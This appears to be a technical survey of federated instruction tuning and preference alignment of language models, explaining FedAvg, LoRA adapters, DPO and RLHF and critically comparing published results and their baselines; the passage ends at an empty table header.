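# Federated instruction tuning and preference alignment of language models

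## Instruction tuning, preference training and federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies into a new shared model and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since photos and typed messages make good training data but people have good reasons not to upload them. Hospitals are the other common example, and Li, Talwalkar and colleagues mention both in *Federated Learning* (2019).

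Federated learning can also be used in the last stages of training a language model, when a system that merely continues text becomes an assistant. For example, four hospitals might each hold a few hundred conversations in which a clinician replied well to a patient, but not be allowed to share them. Or phone users might each have a few hundred chats in which they sometimes tapped the better of two answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, start from the phone example. They point out that the users' questions are as private as their choices, and that European and Californian law may forbid training on either without explicit consent.

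A hospital with 300 conversations has a reason to train a model jointly with others, because a few hundred examples is not much. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, on written answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with revisions up to November 2026, puts a good general-purpose instruction set at around a million prompts, though a small, focused one can be enough for a narrow task.

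### Instruction tuning

A language model fresh from pretraining predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might well carry on with more questions about capitals. Instruction tuning corrects this by training on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of the response:

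$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the language model seen as a distribution over responses, $\theta$ are its trainable parameters, and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the response before token $j$. If the model assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the loss is $-\log 0.36 \approx 1.02$. The loss falls to zero as the probabilities approach one.

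The sum covers only the response tokens because practitioners mask out the prompt, so the hospital's model is trained to write the clinician's reply, not the patient's question. Lambert explains that the loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining, but with smaller batches and a learning rate one or two orders of magnitude lower.

### Learning from preferences

A clinician can pick the better of two replies more quickly than they can write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_1$ that somebody preferred, and a response $y_0$ that they rejected.

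To learn from such pairs one needs some model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score, or reward, $r$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scored response is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities, so two separately trained reward models have no common zero. The model also assumes that each response has a single underlying score and treats any variation in people's choices as noise. Two clients who reliably pick opposite answers violate this assumption, which makes preference disagreement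 a harder problem than variety in the data.

A reward model estimates $r$. It is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number in place of next-token probabilities, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_0)\big)\big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and trained reward models on every pair within each ranking. The models predicted the choices of contractors from the training set 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

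Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy after instruction tuning. The second term, the KL divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can find odd, badly written responses that score well, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

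Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues note that they aligned the model mostly to the stated preferences of their own contractors and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward machinery. It needs a second model and a training loop that keeps sampling fresh responses, and it is often unstable. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective by algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact form:

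$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Write $h_\pi(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the log-ratio between the probabilities that a policy $\pi$ and the reference model give to a response. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. However, it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

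$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_0)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the preferred response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The second measures the same for the rejected response, and training pushes the first above the second.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a recorded preference. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the policy now implies an 80% chance of the recorded choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, it implies only 53%, and reaching 80% would require the relative odds of the two responses to shift by a factor of about a million, though this is only about 15% per token when spread over a preferred response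 of 100 tokens. A smaller $\beta$ therefore leads to a policy that moves further from the reference model to fit the preferences.

During training, each pair changes the parameters in proportion to how wrongly the policy currently ranks its two responses. When Rafailov and colleagues dropped this weighting, the model could degenerate. Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes how the probabilities of both often fall, the rejected one further than the preferred one, and the freed probability may go to text that nobody judged. Several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, but developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. For clients who have to run the training themselves, much of the appeal is that DPO needs no second network or sampling loop.

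### One round of federated averaging

None of these losses depends on where the data sits. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, an open framework for this kind of training, therefore keep the standard federated round and change only the loss that each client minimises. The server sends the current shared model $w_t$ to some or all of the clients. Each client $k$ trains it for a number of steps on its own data and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

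$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Suppose hospital A has 300 conversations, hospital B has 100, and one model parameter is 0.50 at the start of a round. Training raises it to 0.58 at A and lowers it to 0.42 at B. The server computes $0.75 \times 0.58 + 0.25 \times 0.42 = 0.54$, does the same for every other parameter, and starts the next round from the results. An unweighted average would have returned the parameter to 0.50. The choice of weights determines how much each hospital's data influences the model, and FedAvg gives A three times the weight of B because A has three times as many conversations.

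Whether averaging two neural networks works can depend on their starting values. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. When the networks had started from different random values, their average performed badly. When they had started from the same values, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives its clients the same starting values by restarting all of them from the shared model every round.

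Averaging after many local steps is still risky. If every client took one full gradient step before averaging, the result would match a step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With more local steps, this equivalence no longer holds, and the clients' models can diverge from one another when their data are non-identical (drawn from different distributions). However, taking more local steps reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds.

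### Adapters and the cost of the exchange

In each round, every participating client downloads a model and uploads its updated version. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. At 1 megabyte per second, uploading a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take nearly four hours every round. In their survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call full fine-tuning impractical in this setting because of both the resources needed for training and the amount of data transferred.

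The common remedy is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for other reasons. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k)$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model. A square GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304 at rank $r = 4$. For all of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

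Each client receives the base model once, before training starts, and then exchanges only the LoRA adapters with the server. In their preference experiments, Ye and colleagues trained and sent 4.194 million of the model's 6,738 million parameters, or 0.06%. At two bytes each, that is about 8 megabytes, which reduces the four-hour upload to eight seconds.

Even with adapters, each client has to store and run the frozen base model. Adapters also reduce training memory far less than they reduce the upload. For GPT-3, they cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Ye and colleagues compressed their base model to 8-bit integers and could then do instruction tuning on one consumer graphics card. A hospital can buy such a card, but training on a phone would be harder.

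The other drawback is an averaging error. Servers usually average the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, but the product of two averages is not the average of the products. If one client's $B$ and $A$ are the single numbers 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3, their updates are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately first gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. Guo and colleagues describe FLoRA, a method that avoids this error by stacking the clients' adapters.

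### Organisations and devices as clients

The hospitals and the phone users are examples of two different engineering problems. A 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, gave them their usual names, cross-silo for organisations and cross-device for phones and similar devices. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, write that there are usually fewer than a hundred organisations in the first case and up to millions of devices in the second. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), devices may also hold less data each, and they work under stricter limits on computation and communication. Phones typically take part only while they are charging on unmetered wi-fi, so the server works with a changing subset of them, whereas a hospital can take part in every round.

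Federated learning across devices is already used in products. Apple was using it by 2019 for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) describe systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and report that the field has scaled to millions of devices. They also list large models among the trends that strain the traditional framework. Most federated research on language models uses few clients. Ye and colleagues simulated between 4 and 50 clients on a single graphics card in their instruction-tuning experiments, which is much closer to a group of hospitals than to a population of phones.

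### Data that stays put can still leak

Keeping the conversations inside the hospital prevents the raw text from being copied, but the update sent out is computed from that text and can reveal information about it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model whose inputs are word counts. Its gradient is non-zero exactly for the words a user typed, so anyone who sees the update can list those words. Recovering information from the sum of many updates to a dense network is harder but still possible. Masking the prompt in the instruction-tuning loss does not protect the patient's question, because the question still enters the calculation as context for the reply.

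The finished model can also expose private data, since every client receives it and language models can leak data from their training sets. Secure aggregation and differential privacy are partial defences. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the combined update, and differential privacy adds noise that bounds how much any one client's data can change the result. What a server can infer from a person's preferences is a separate question. Even these general defences require some trust. Daly and colleagues list verifying the server's differential-privacy guarantees as an open problem, so a hospital that relies on the server to add the noise has limited means of checking that it does.

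## Federated instruction tuning and its baselines

Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, were the first to attempt instruction tuning across clients. Their method, FedIT, applies FedAvg to LoRA adapters that each client trains with the instruction-tuning loss. Later papers often use it as a baseline.

### The FedIT algorithm

Every client starts with the same frozen base model $w$ and the same small adapter $\Delta w^{(0)}$. Round $k$ then runs as follows:

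1. The server selects a set of clients. Zhang and colleagues draw them at random, partly to mimic a real system in which some devices are busy.
2. Each selected client trains the adapter on its own instructions and responses, and sends back the matrices $A$ and $B$ for every adapted layer.
3. The server averages the clients' $A$ matrices and, separately, their $B$ matrices. The two averages form the adapter $\Delta w^{(k+1)}$ for the next round.

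After the last round the server can add $BA$ to the base weights permanently, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

Because step 3 averages $A$ and $B$ separately, it introduces the averaging error described earlier. For $m$ equally weighted clients, the error in each weight matrix is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i B_i A_i - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (B_i - \bar{B})(A_i - \bar{A})$$

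where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages. The right-hand side is a covariance, so the error is small when the clients' adapters resemble each other. Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, analyse the same error for a variant of LoRA, and found that their clients' adapters grew more alike as training went on.

FedIT still improves the model substantially despite this error. In one test by Zhang, Hu and Xu, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a large collection of written tasks, it raised the overlap with reference answers (Rouge-L) from 33.8 for the untuned model to 66.9. FLoRA, which averages the products exactly, stayed at 33.8. Its clients had adapters of different sizes, which made the task harder, but Zhang, Hu and Xu attribute the failure to FLoRA restarting every adapter from random values each round. It is risky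 to draw conclusions about FLoRA from this test, because they were proposing a rival method and FLoRA's score did not change at all. Even so, exact averaging clearly does not guarantee a better model.

### Shepherd-7B and its 20 questions

Zhang and colleagues tested FedIT on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and called the resulting model Shepherd-7B. They trained it on Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks. They split the data among 100 clients of very different sizes, each with only some of the eight categories of instruction. Training ran for 20 rounds, with 5 clients per round, and took two hours on one 24-gigabyte graphics card.

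GPT-4 compared Shepherd-7B with each of five other models on 20 questions of types absent from the training data. It scored both answers to each question from 1 to 10 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Shepherd-7B scored 0.919 times as much as a model trained centrally on all of Dolly-15k, 1.09 to 1.11 times as much as three models each trained on a single client's data, and 1.155 times as much as LLaMA-7B without instruction tuning.

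These baselines answer different questions:

- The untuned model shows whether the training did any good at all.
- A local model, trained on one client's data, shows whether that client gains by joining. A hospital deciding whether to take part would care most about this one.
- The centralized model has all the data in one place, so the gap to it measures the cost of keeping the data apart.
- Another federated algorithm shows only which way of combining updates works better. Both could be worse than leaving the model alone.

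The Shepherd-7B experiment is one of the few with all of these except the last, but its 20 questions are too few to say much. Shepherd-7B led the first local model by 11 points in total, or 0.55 per question. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the difference varied between questions. If its standard deviation was 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.9 points either side, and the lead could easily be chance. Beating all three local models adds less evidence than it seems to, because every comparison uses the same 20 Shepherd-7B answers. GPT-4's scores for those answers also varied, from 129.0 to 131.8 points in total, depending on which model's answers they were compared with.

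The models also differed in how much training they had. A client held about 150 examples on average, so one pass in batches of 32 takes about five updates. The local models got one such pass, while Shepherd-7B got 20 rounds, so some of its lead may come from longer training rather than from other clients' data. In the comparison with the centralized model, Shepherd-7B was at a disadvantage. With 5 of 100 clients drawn each round, each client had a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of never taking part. Shepherd-7B therefore probably never trained on data from about a third of the clients, which could explain part of its shortfall.

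### Seven algorithms against local training

Ye and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in OpenFedLLM. They compared local training, FedAvg and six FedAvg variants by training Llama2-7B on general, financial, medical and programming data.

Two of the variants change how the clients train. FedProx adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$ to each client's loss, which discourages the local model $w$ from moving far from the shared model $w_t$. SCAFFOLD corrects each client's gradients using an estimate of how they differ from the average across clients. The other four change only the server's update, treating the average of the clients' changes as a gradient. FedAvgM adds momentum, so part of each round's update carries over to the next, while FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam adapt the step size for each parameter.

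The experiments divided 10,000 to 20,000 examples among 10 to 50 clients, 2 to 5 of which trained for 10 steps in each round. The clients held random splits of one public dataset, except in a test where each client's data came from a different domain.

| Method | General (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Finance (F1) | Medical (accuracy) | Code (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2.84 | 0.713 | 0.398 | 0.168 |
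| FedAvg | 3.35 | 0.795 | 0.446 | 0.231 |
| FedProx | 3.20 | 0.794 | 0.446 | 0.229 |
| SCAFFOLD | 3.49 | 0.809 | 0.443 | 0.238 |
| FedAvgM | 3.46 | 0.803 | 0.443 | 0.228 |
| FedAdagrad | 3.35 | 0.804 | 0.446 | 0.244 |
| FedYogi | 3.24 | 0.755 | 0.425 | 0.226 |
| FedAdam | 3.41 | 0.754 | 0.434 | 0.236 |

MT-Bench uses a strong language model to score responses in two-turn conversations. The finance figure is the average over four sentiment-labelling tests, and the medical figure is the average over nine question-answering tests. The MBPP figure is the share of Python problems that the tested model solves on its first attempt.

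Every federated algorithm beat local training in all four columns. This is better evidence than Shepherd-7B's because it covers many tests and thousands of questions. But the federated algorithms did not beat local training on every individual test. FedAvg and local training scored nearly the same on a set of reasoning problems (32.2 and 32.5), and three of the seven algorithms did worse than local training on one set of Python problems.

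A bigger problem is that Ye and colleagues report no scores for an untuned model in these comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, FedAvg scored 45.1 and local training 38.7. They suggest that the federated models preserved knowledge better and that local training was more prone to overfitting. If so, part of FedAvg's lead comes from damage done by local training, and a client might have done just as well on MMLU by not training at all. FedAvg's lead on MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question, is also hard to interpret without an untuned model. The local model got 20.4% right and FedAvg 24.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The improvement may reflect learning to answer in the expected form more than learning medicine.

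### Beating GPT-4 at sentiment labels

In OpenFedLLM, the federated models beat GPT-4 in finance. Averaged over the three tests with GPT-4 results, the model trained with FedAvg had an F1 score of 0.840, compared with 0.757 for GPT-4 and 0.742 for the local model.

The task was to label a headline or a post as positive, negative or neutral, and the training responses averaged three tokens. About four fifths of FedAvg's lead over GPT-4 came from one test, FiQA-SA, where FedAvg scored 0.826 and GPT-4 0.630. On the other two tests, GPT-4 was 2 to 4 points behind. FiQA-SA's original labels are numbers between −1 and 1, so converting them into three classes requires choosing cutoffs for neutral. A model can learn such conventions from thousands of labelled examples, which a general-purpose model has not been trained on.

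The result shows that a small model with task-specific training can beat a large one without it at a narrow labelling task. The local model fell short of GPT-4, so a bank still has good reason to want more labelled data, which federated training provided. But the comparison did not test whether the federated model could write a financial report, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Why no algorithm won everywhere

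SCAFFOLD came first on MT-Bench and in finance, and FedAdagrad did best on 6 of the 11 code metrics. FedYogi had the highest MMLU score of the seven methods but ranked near the bottom in finance. Plain FedAvg tied for first on the medical average.

One likely reason is that the clients' data were too similar for the variants to help much. FedProx and SCAFFOLD are designed to keep client models from diverging when their data distributions differ, but random splits of one dataset have nearly identical distributions. The remaining differences between methods come mostly from step size and momentum, whose best values depend on the task, and from ordinary noise between runs.

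In *FlowerTune*, a public leaderboard for federated fine-tuning, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. FedProx was best on general knowledge, FedAvg on medicine, and FedAvgM on finance and code, but the three were always within about 2 points of each other. The choice of base model mattered far more. Starting from its developers' instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the raw one raised the general-knowledge score from 42.8% to 64.5% but lowered the finance score from 66.1% to 37.2%. Anyone setting up a federation should probably focus on picking a base model before worrying about the averaging rule.

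### Newer base models

Gao and colleagues trained 26 base models but compared them only with each other. Some of the results are hard to interpret without an untuned baseline. For instance, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 1.0% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores so far below chance is almost certainly failing to give its answers in the format the grader requires, but without a score from before training, nobody can tell whether federated training caused this.

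Training can make a model worse at some tasks while improving it on the training objective. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) reports federated instruction tuning of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model's loss on unseen instructions of the same kind fell from 1.94 to about 1.35, but its accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and by 2 to 3 points on two other benchmarks. Accuracy dropped with every federated method in the study, so comparing those methods only with one another would have hidden the drop. Llama-3.2-3B's scores stayed level or rose slightly.

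The most direct recent estimate of what clients gain from federated training comes from Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on medical exams and financial sentiment, using plain FedAvg across five simulated institutions. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the federated Qwen3-8B model answered 68.3% of questions correctly, compared with 69.6% for the centralized model and an average of 55.4% for the local models. On MedMCQA, the corresponding figures were 71.8%, 74.6% and 54.7%.

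The small gap between federated and centralized training looks believable, though each figure seems to come from one run. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2 points higher on MedMCQA with federated than with centralized training, so differences of that size probably mean little.

There is more reason to doubt the large gap between federated and local training. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues made the data non-identical by giving each institution a different mix of correct answers, so one might have many questions whose answer is C and few whose answer is A. A model trained on that data can learn to favour C, which has nothing to do with medicine, and real hospitals would not differ in this way. In finance the letters stand for sentiments, so the skew is more realistic, but the gap can still depend on how the client trains. On FiQA-SA, the local Qwen3-4B models averaged 65.5% with LoRA and 85.4% with IA3,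 a method that trains far fewer parameters. The best federated score was 88.5%, which is 23 points above local LoRA but only about 3 above local IA3. On the other three datasets, the best federated score for this model was still 8 to 17 points above the best local one.

In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used clinical notes from different institutions, so the differences between the sites' data were real. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to find medical problems, tests and drugs in the notes, and the relations between them. In a two-site federation, their method scored an F1 of 0.850 at finding these items in the notes of MIMIC-III, a widely used hospital dataset, compared with 0.345 for the untuned model and 0.856 for the centralized one. With a third site, the gap widened, with federated training scoring 0.803 and centralized training 0.840.

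For relations in the same notes, the federated model scored 0.860 and single-site training scored 0.648. The single-site figure is an average over models from each site, including one that was not trained on any MIMIC-III notes. A hospital that trains on its own notes and uses the model on its own patients would presumably do better than 0.648, and so would gain less from joining the federation.

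The baselines in these studies are patchy:

| Study | Untuned | Local | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Shepherd-7B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ye and colleagues (OpenFedLLM) | no | yes | no |
| Gao and colleagues (FlowerTune) | no | no | no |
| Zhang, Hu and Xu | yes | no | no |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

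Of the two studies with all three baselines, one is based on 20 questions and the other covers only extracting information from clinical notes. The evidence that federated training performs nearly as well as centralized training is fairly good for tasks with short, checkable answers, but much weaker for open-ended instruction following, which is what most people want from an assistant.

### Real clients

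As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a report of federated instruction tuning or preference training on real clients, meaning separate organisations or devices that each hold their own private data. Companies may be doing it without publishing. Google, Apple and Meta already use federated learning in products, but the published examples, such as keyboards, involve a different kind of task.

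The experiments use simulated clients. Zhang and colleagues trained their clients one after another on the same graphics card, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues represented five institutions with five partitions of public datasets on one machine. Many set-ups have barely changed since 2023. *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026) still uses Dolly-15k with four clients, and *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) still includes LLaMA-7B with ten clients.

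Ye, Ge and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier work all relied on artificial splits of the data. For *FedLLM-Bench*, they divided public chat and annotation data by the person or internet address it came from. This gave them between 38 and 747 clients per dataset, with very uneven amounts of data. In one dataset of chatbot questions, 237 users had an average of 26 examples each. The training was still simulated, but federated training generally beat local training here too, which is reassuring because these clients differ in the ways that real users do.

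The clinical work of Li, Chen and colleagues was closer to a real hospital setting, but it was not a live federation either. Their case study at the Yale New Haven Health System used 291 sentences from four patients' records to simulate a new site with few labelled examples.

A real federation would have to cope with delays, slow connections and limited bandwidth, which a simulation can leave out. Zhang and colleagues list all three as still missing from their own framework. Someone at each client would also have to turn raw records into instructions with good responses, which has already been done in the public datasets that researchers use.

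Hardware is probably not the obstacle for hospitals. In the Sherpa.ai experiments, a client training Qwen3-8B with a compressed base model needed about 21 gigabytes of graphics memory and sent roughly 150 megabytes per round. Federated tuning on phones is further off. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes fine-tuning small versions of current model families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on real phones, but the training ran on individual devices, with no server combining the results.

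## Clients whose instructions cover different tasks

When researchers split one dataset at random, every client ends up with much the same tasks. The tasks of real organisations would differ more. A hospital might hold replies to patients, a bank headlines with sentiment labels, and a software company programming questions. Under this task heterogeneity, clients hold different instructions but would accept each other's answers.

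Task heterogeneity is a milder problem than preference disagreement because an instruction usually indicates which task it belongs to, so a single model could in principle do every task well. A small adapter trained through rounds of averaging may not achieve this.

### Why variety both helps and hurts

FedIT's inventors argued that more varied instructions help the shared model generalise. The opposing claim is that training on different tasks makes the clients' models diverge, so averaging them destroys part of what each has learned. *FedProxy* (2026), a paper on federated training through small proxy models, describes two ways this can happen.

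Suppose four equally weighted clients train an adapter, and only the math client's task requires changing a certain parameter. If that client raises it by 0.08 and the others leave it unchanged, averaging dilutes the increase to 0.02. If two clients' tasks instead require opposite changes, +0.08 and −0.08, the changes cancel and the average stays the same. Dilution seems less serious, because the math client can raise the parameter further in the next round, while opposite changes cancel again every round.

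Whether federated training beats local training can depend on which tasks are tested. In *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on eight clients with 600 examples each. Each client had data for only one of four tasks: detecting paraphrases, turning structured data into sentences, and two kinds of summarising. On the clients' own tasks, the federated method FedIT scored 0.546 on Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, and local training scored 0.553. On all four tasks, FedIT scored 0.570 and local training 0.255.

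A client that only does its own task therefore gained nothing by joining, while one that might need the other tasks gained a great deal. Local training's 0.007 lead is too small to mean much, because the shared model's scores on the two tests differ by 0.024, even though both tests seem to weight the four tasks equally and should have given it about the same score.

The gain from joining also depends on how mixed each client's own data is. Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*, gave 12 clients data from six classification tasks and varied how evenly each client's data covered them. They tested every client on its own mix of tasks. A higher concentration parameter means a more even mix:

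| Concentration | FedIT accuracy (%) | Local accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one task per client) | 61.0 | 75.8 |
| 0.1 | 68.6 | 73.8 |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| 1.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| 50 (nearly even) | 70.1 | 64.6 |

Local training scored 15 points higher than federated training when each client had a single task, and 5 points lower when all clients had nearly the same mix of tasks. The 15-point gap would probably be smaller for an instruction-tuned model. Salehi and colleagues used a small encoder that outputs a class label, and the labels mean quite different things in different tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a review is positive. An instruction-tuned model receives an instruction that specifies which question to answer.

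### One shared model against four specialists

Ye and colleagues tried a starker version with instruction tuning. Four clients held 5,000 examples each, of general instructions, math, code and financial sentiment. The researchers trained one model on each client's data alone and a fifth with FedAvg, then tested all five in every domain:

| Model | General (MT-Bench, first turn) | Math (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Finance (F1) |
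|---|---|---|---|---|
| General client | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Math client | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code client | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance client | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| FedAvg | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

FedAvg had the best average rank, 1.75, ahead of the math client's model at 2.5. (Ye and colleagues report 1.4 and 2.0, apparently because they divided the sums by five instead of four, but the order is the same.) In math, code and finance, FedAvg did worse than the model from the client specializing in that domain, so only the general client got a better model for its own domain by joining.

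The evidence for a loss is stronger in math than in code. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and the math specialist solved about 55 more than the shared model, which is unlikely to be luck in the choice of questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, of which the code specialist solved 27 and the shared model 22, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the general and math clients' models also solved 22, so the shared model shows no sign of having learned anything from the code client.

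Average rank also favors generalist models. A bank that only wants sentiment labels would do better to ignore it and train alone, since joining would lower its F1 by 3 points. Joining looks worthwhile if the bank also wants a model that can hold a conversation, because the shared model scored 4.6 out of 10 on general questions and the bank's own model scored 2.2.

### The cost of an uneven split

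Zhang, Hu and Xu measured how much less the shared model improves when clients have different tasks. In their FedIT test, Rouge-L rose from 33.8 to 66.9 when the clients held even shares of the data from 613 tasks in Natural Instructions, a large public collection. It rose only to 61.3 when each client held just 20 of the tasks. The paper gives these improvements as 33.06% and 27.46%, but those figures are Rouge-L points. The relative gains are 98% and 81%.

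The uneven split therefore lowered the score by 5.6 points, about a sixth of the gain. Some of this drop may be due to how few tasks each round covered rather than to conflicts between tasks. The experiments had between 50 and 200 clients, of which 10% trained in each round, so a round covered at most 400 of the 613 tasks. The effect also varied between methods. HETLoRA, which lets clients train adapters of different sizes, scored slightly higher with the uneven split (58.8) than with the even one (58.1).

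Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Cross-Client Domain Coverage for Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, split data among 10 or 100 clients at four levels of unevenness. Scores did not consistently rise or fall as the split became more uneven. But each experiment covered only one field, either medicine, finance or math. Updates from two clients with different kinds of medical question probably conflict less than updates from two clients with unrelated tasks.

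### Covering the whole domain

Wang and colleagues argue that what matters more is whether the clients' examples, taken together, cover the domain. To measure this, they take each example $r$ in a reference set $R$, find the most similar example $c$ in the clients' combined data $C$, and average the similarities:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max_{c \in C} \cos(r, c)$$

Here $\cos(r, c)$ is the cosine similarity between the numerical representations (embeddings) of the two examples. Coverage is 1 when the clients hold a perfect match for every reference example.

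FedDCA fills gaps in the clients' private instructions with public ones. Each client groups its private instructions by similarity and sends the server the centre of each group. The server selects as many centres as there are clients, swapping them one at a time until no swap makes the selection cover the uploaded centres better. It then sends each client the public instructions nearest to one selected centre. In the experiments, each of the ten clients had 100 private instructions and received 1,000 public ones.

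| Training data | Math coverage | Math score (%) | Medical coverage | Medical score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
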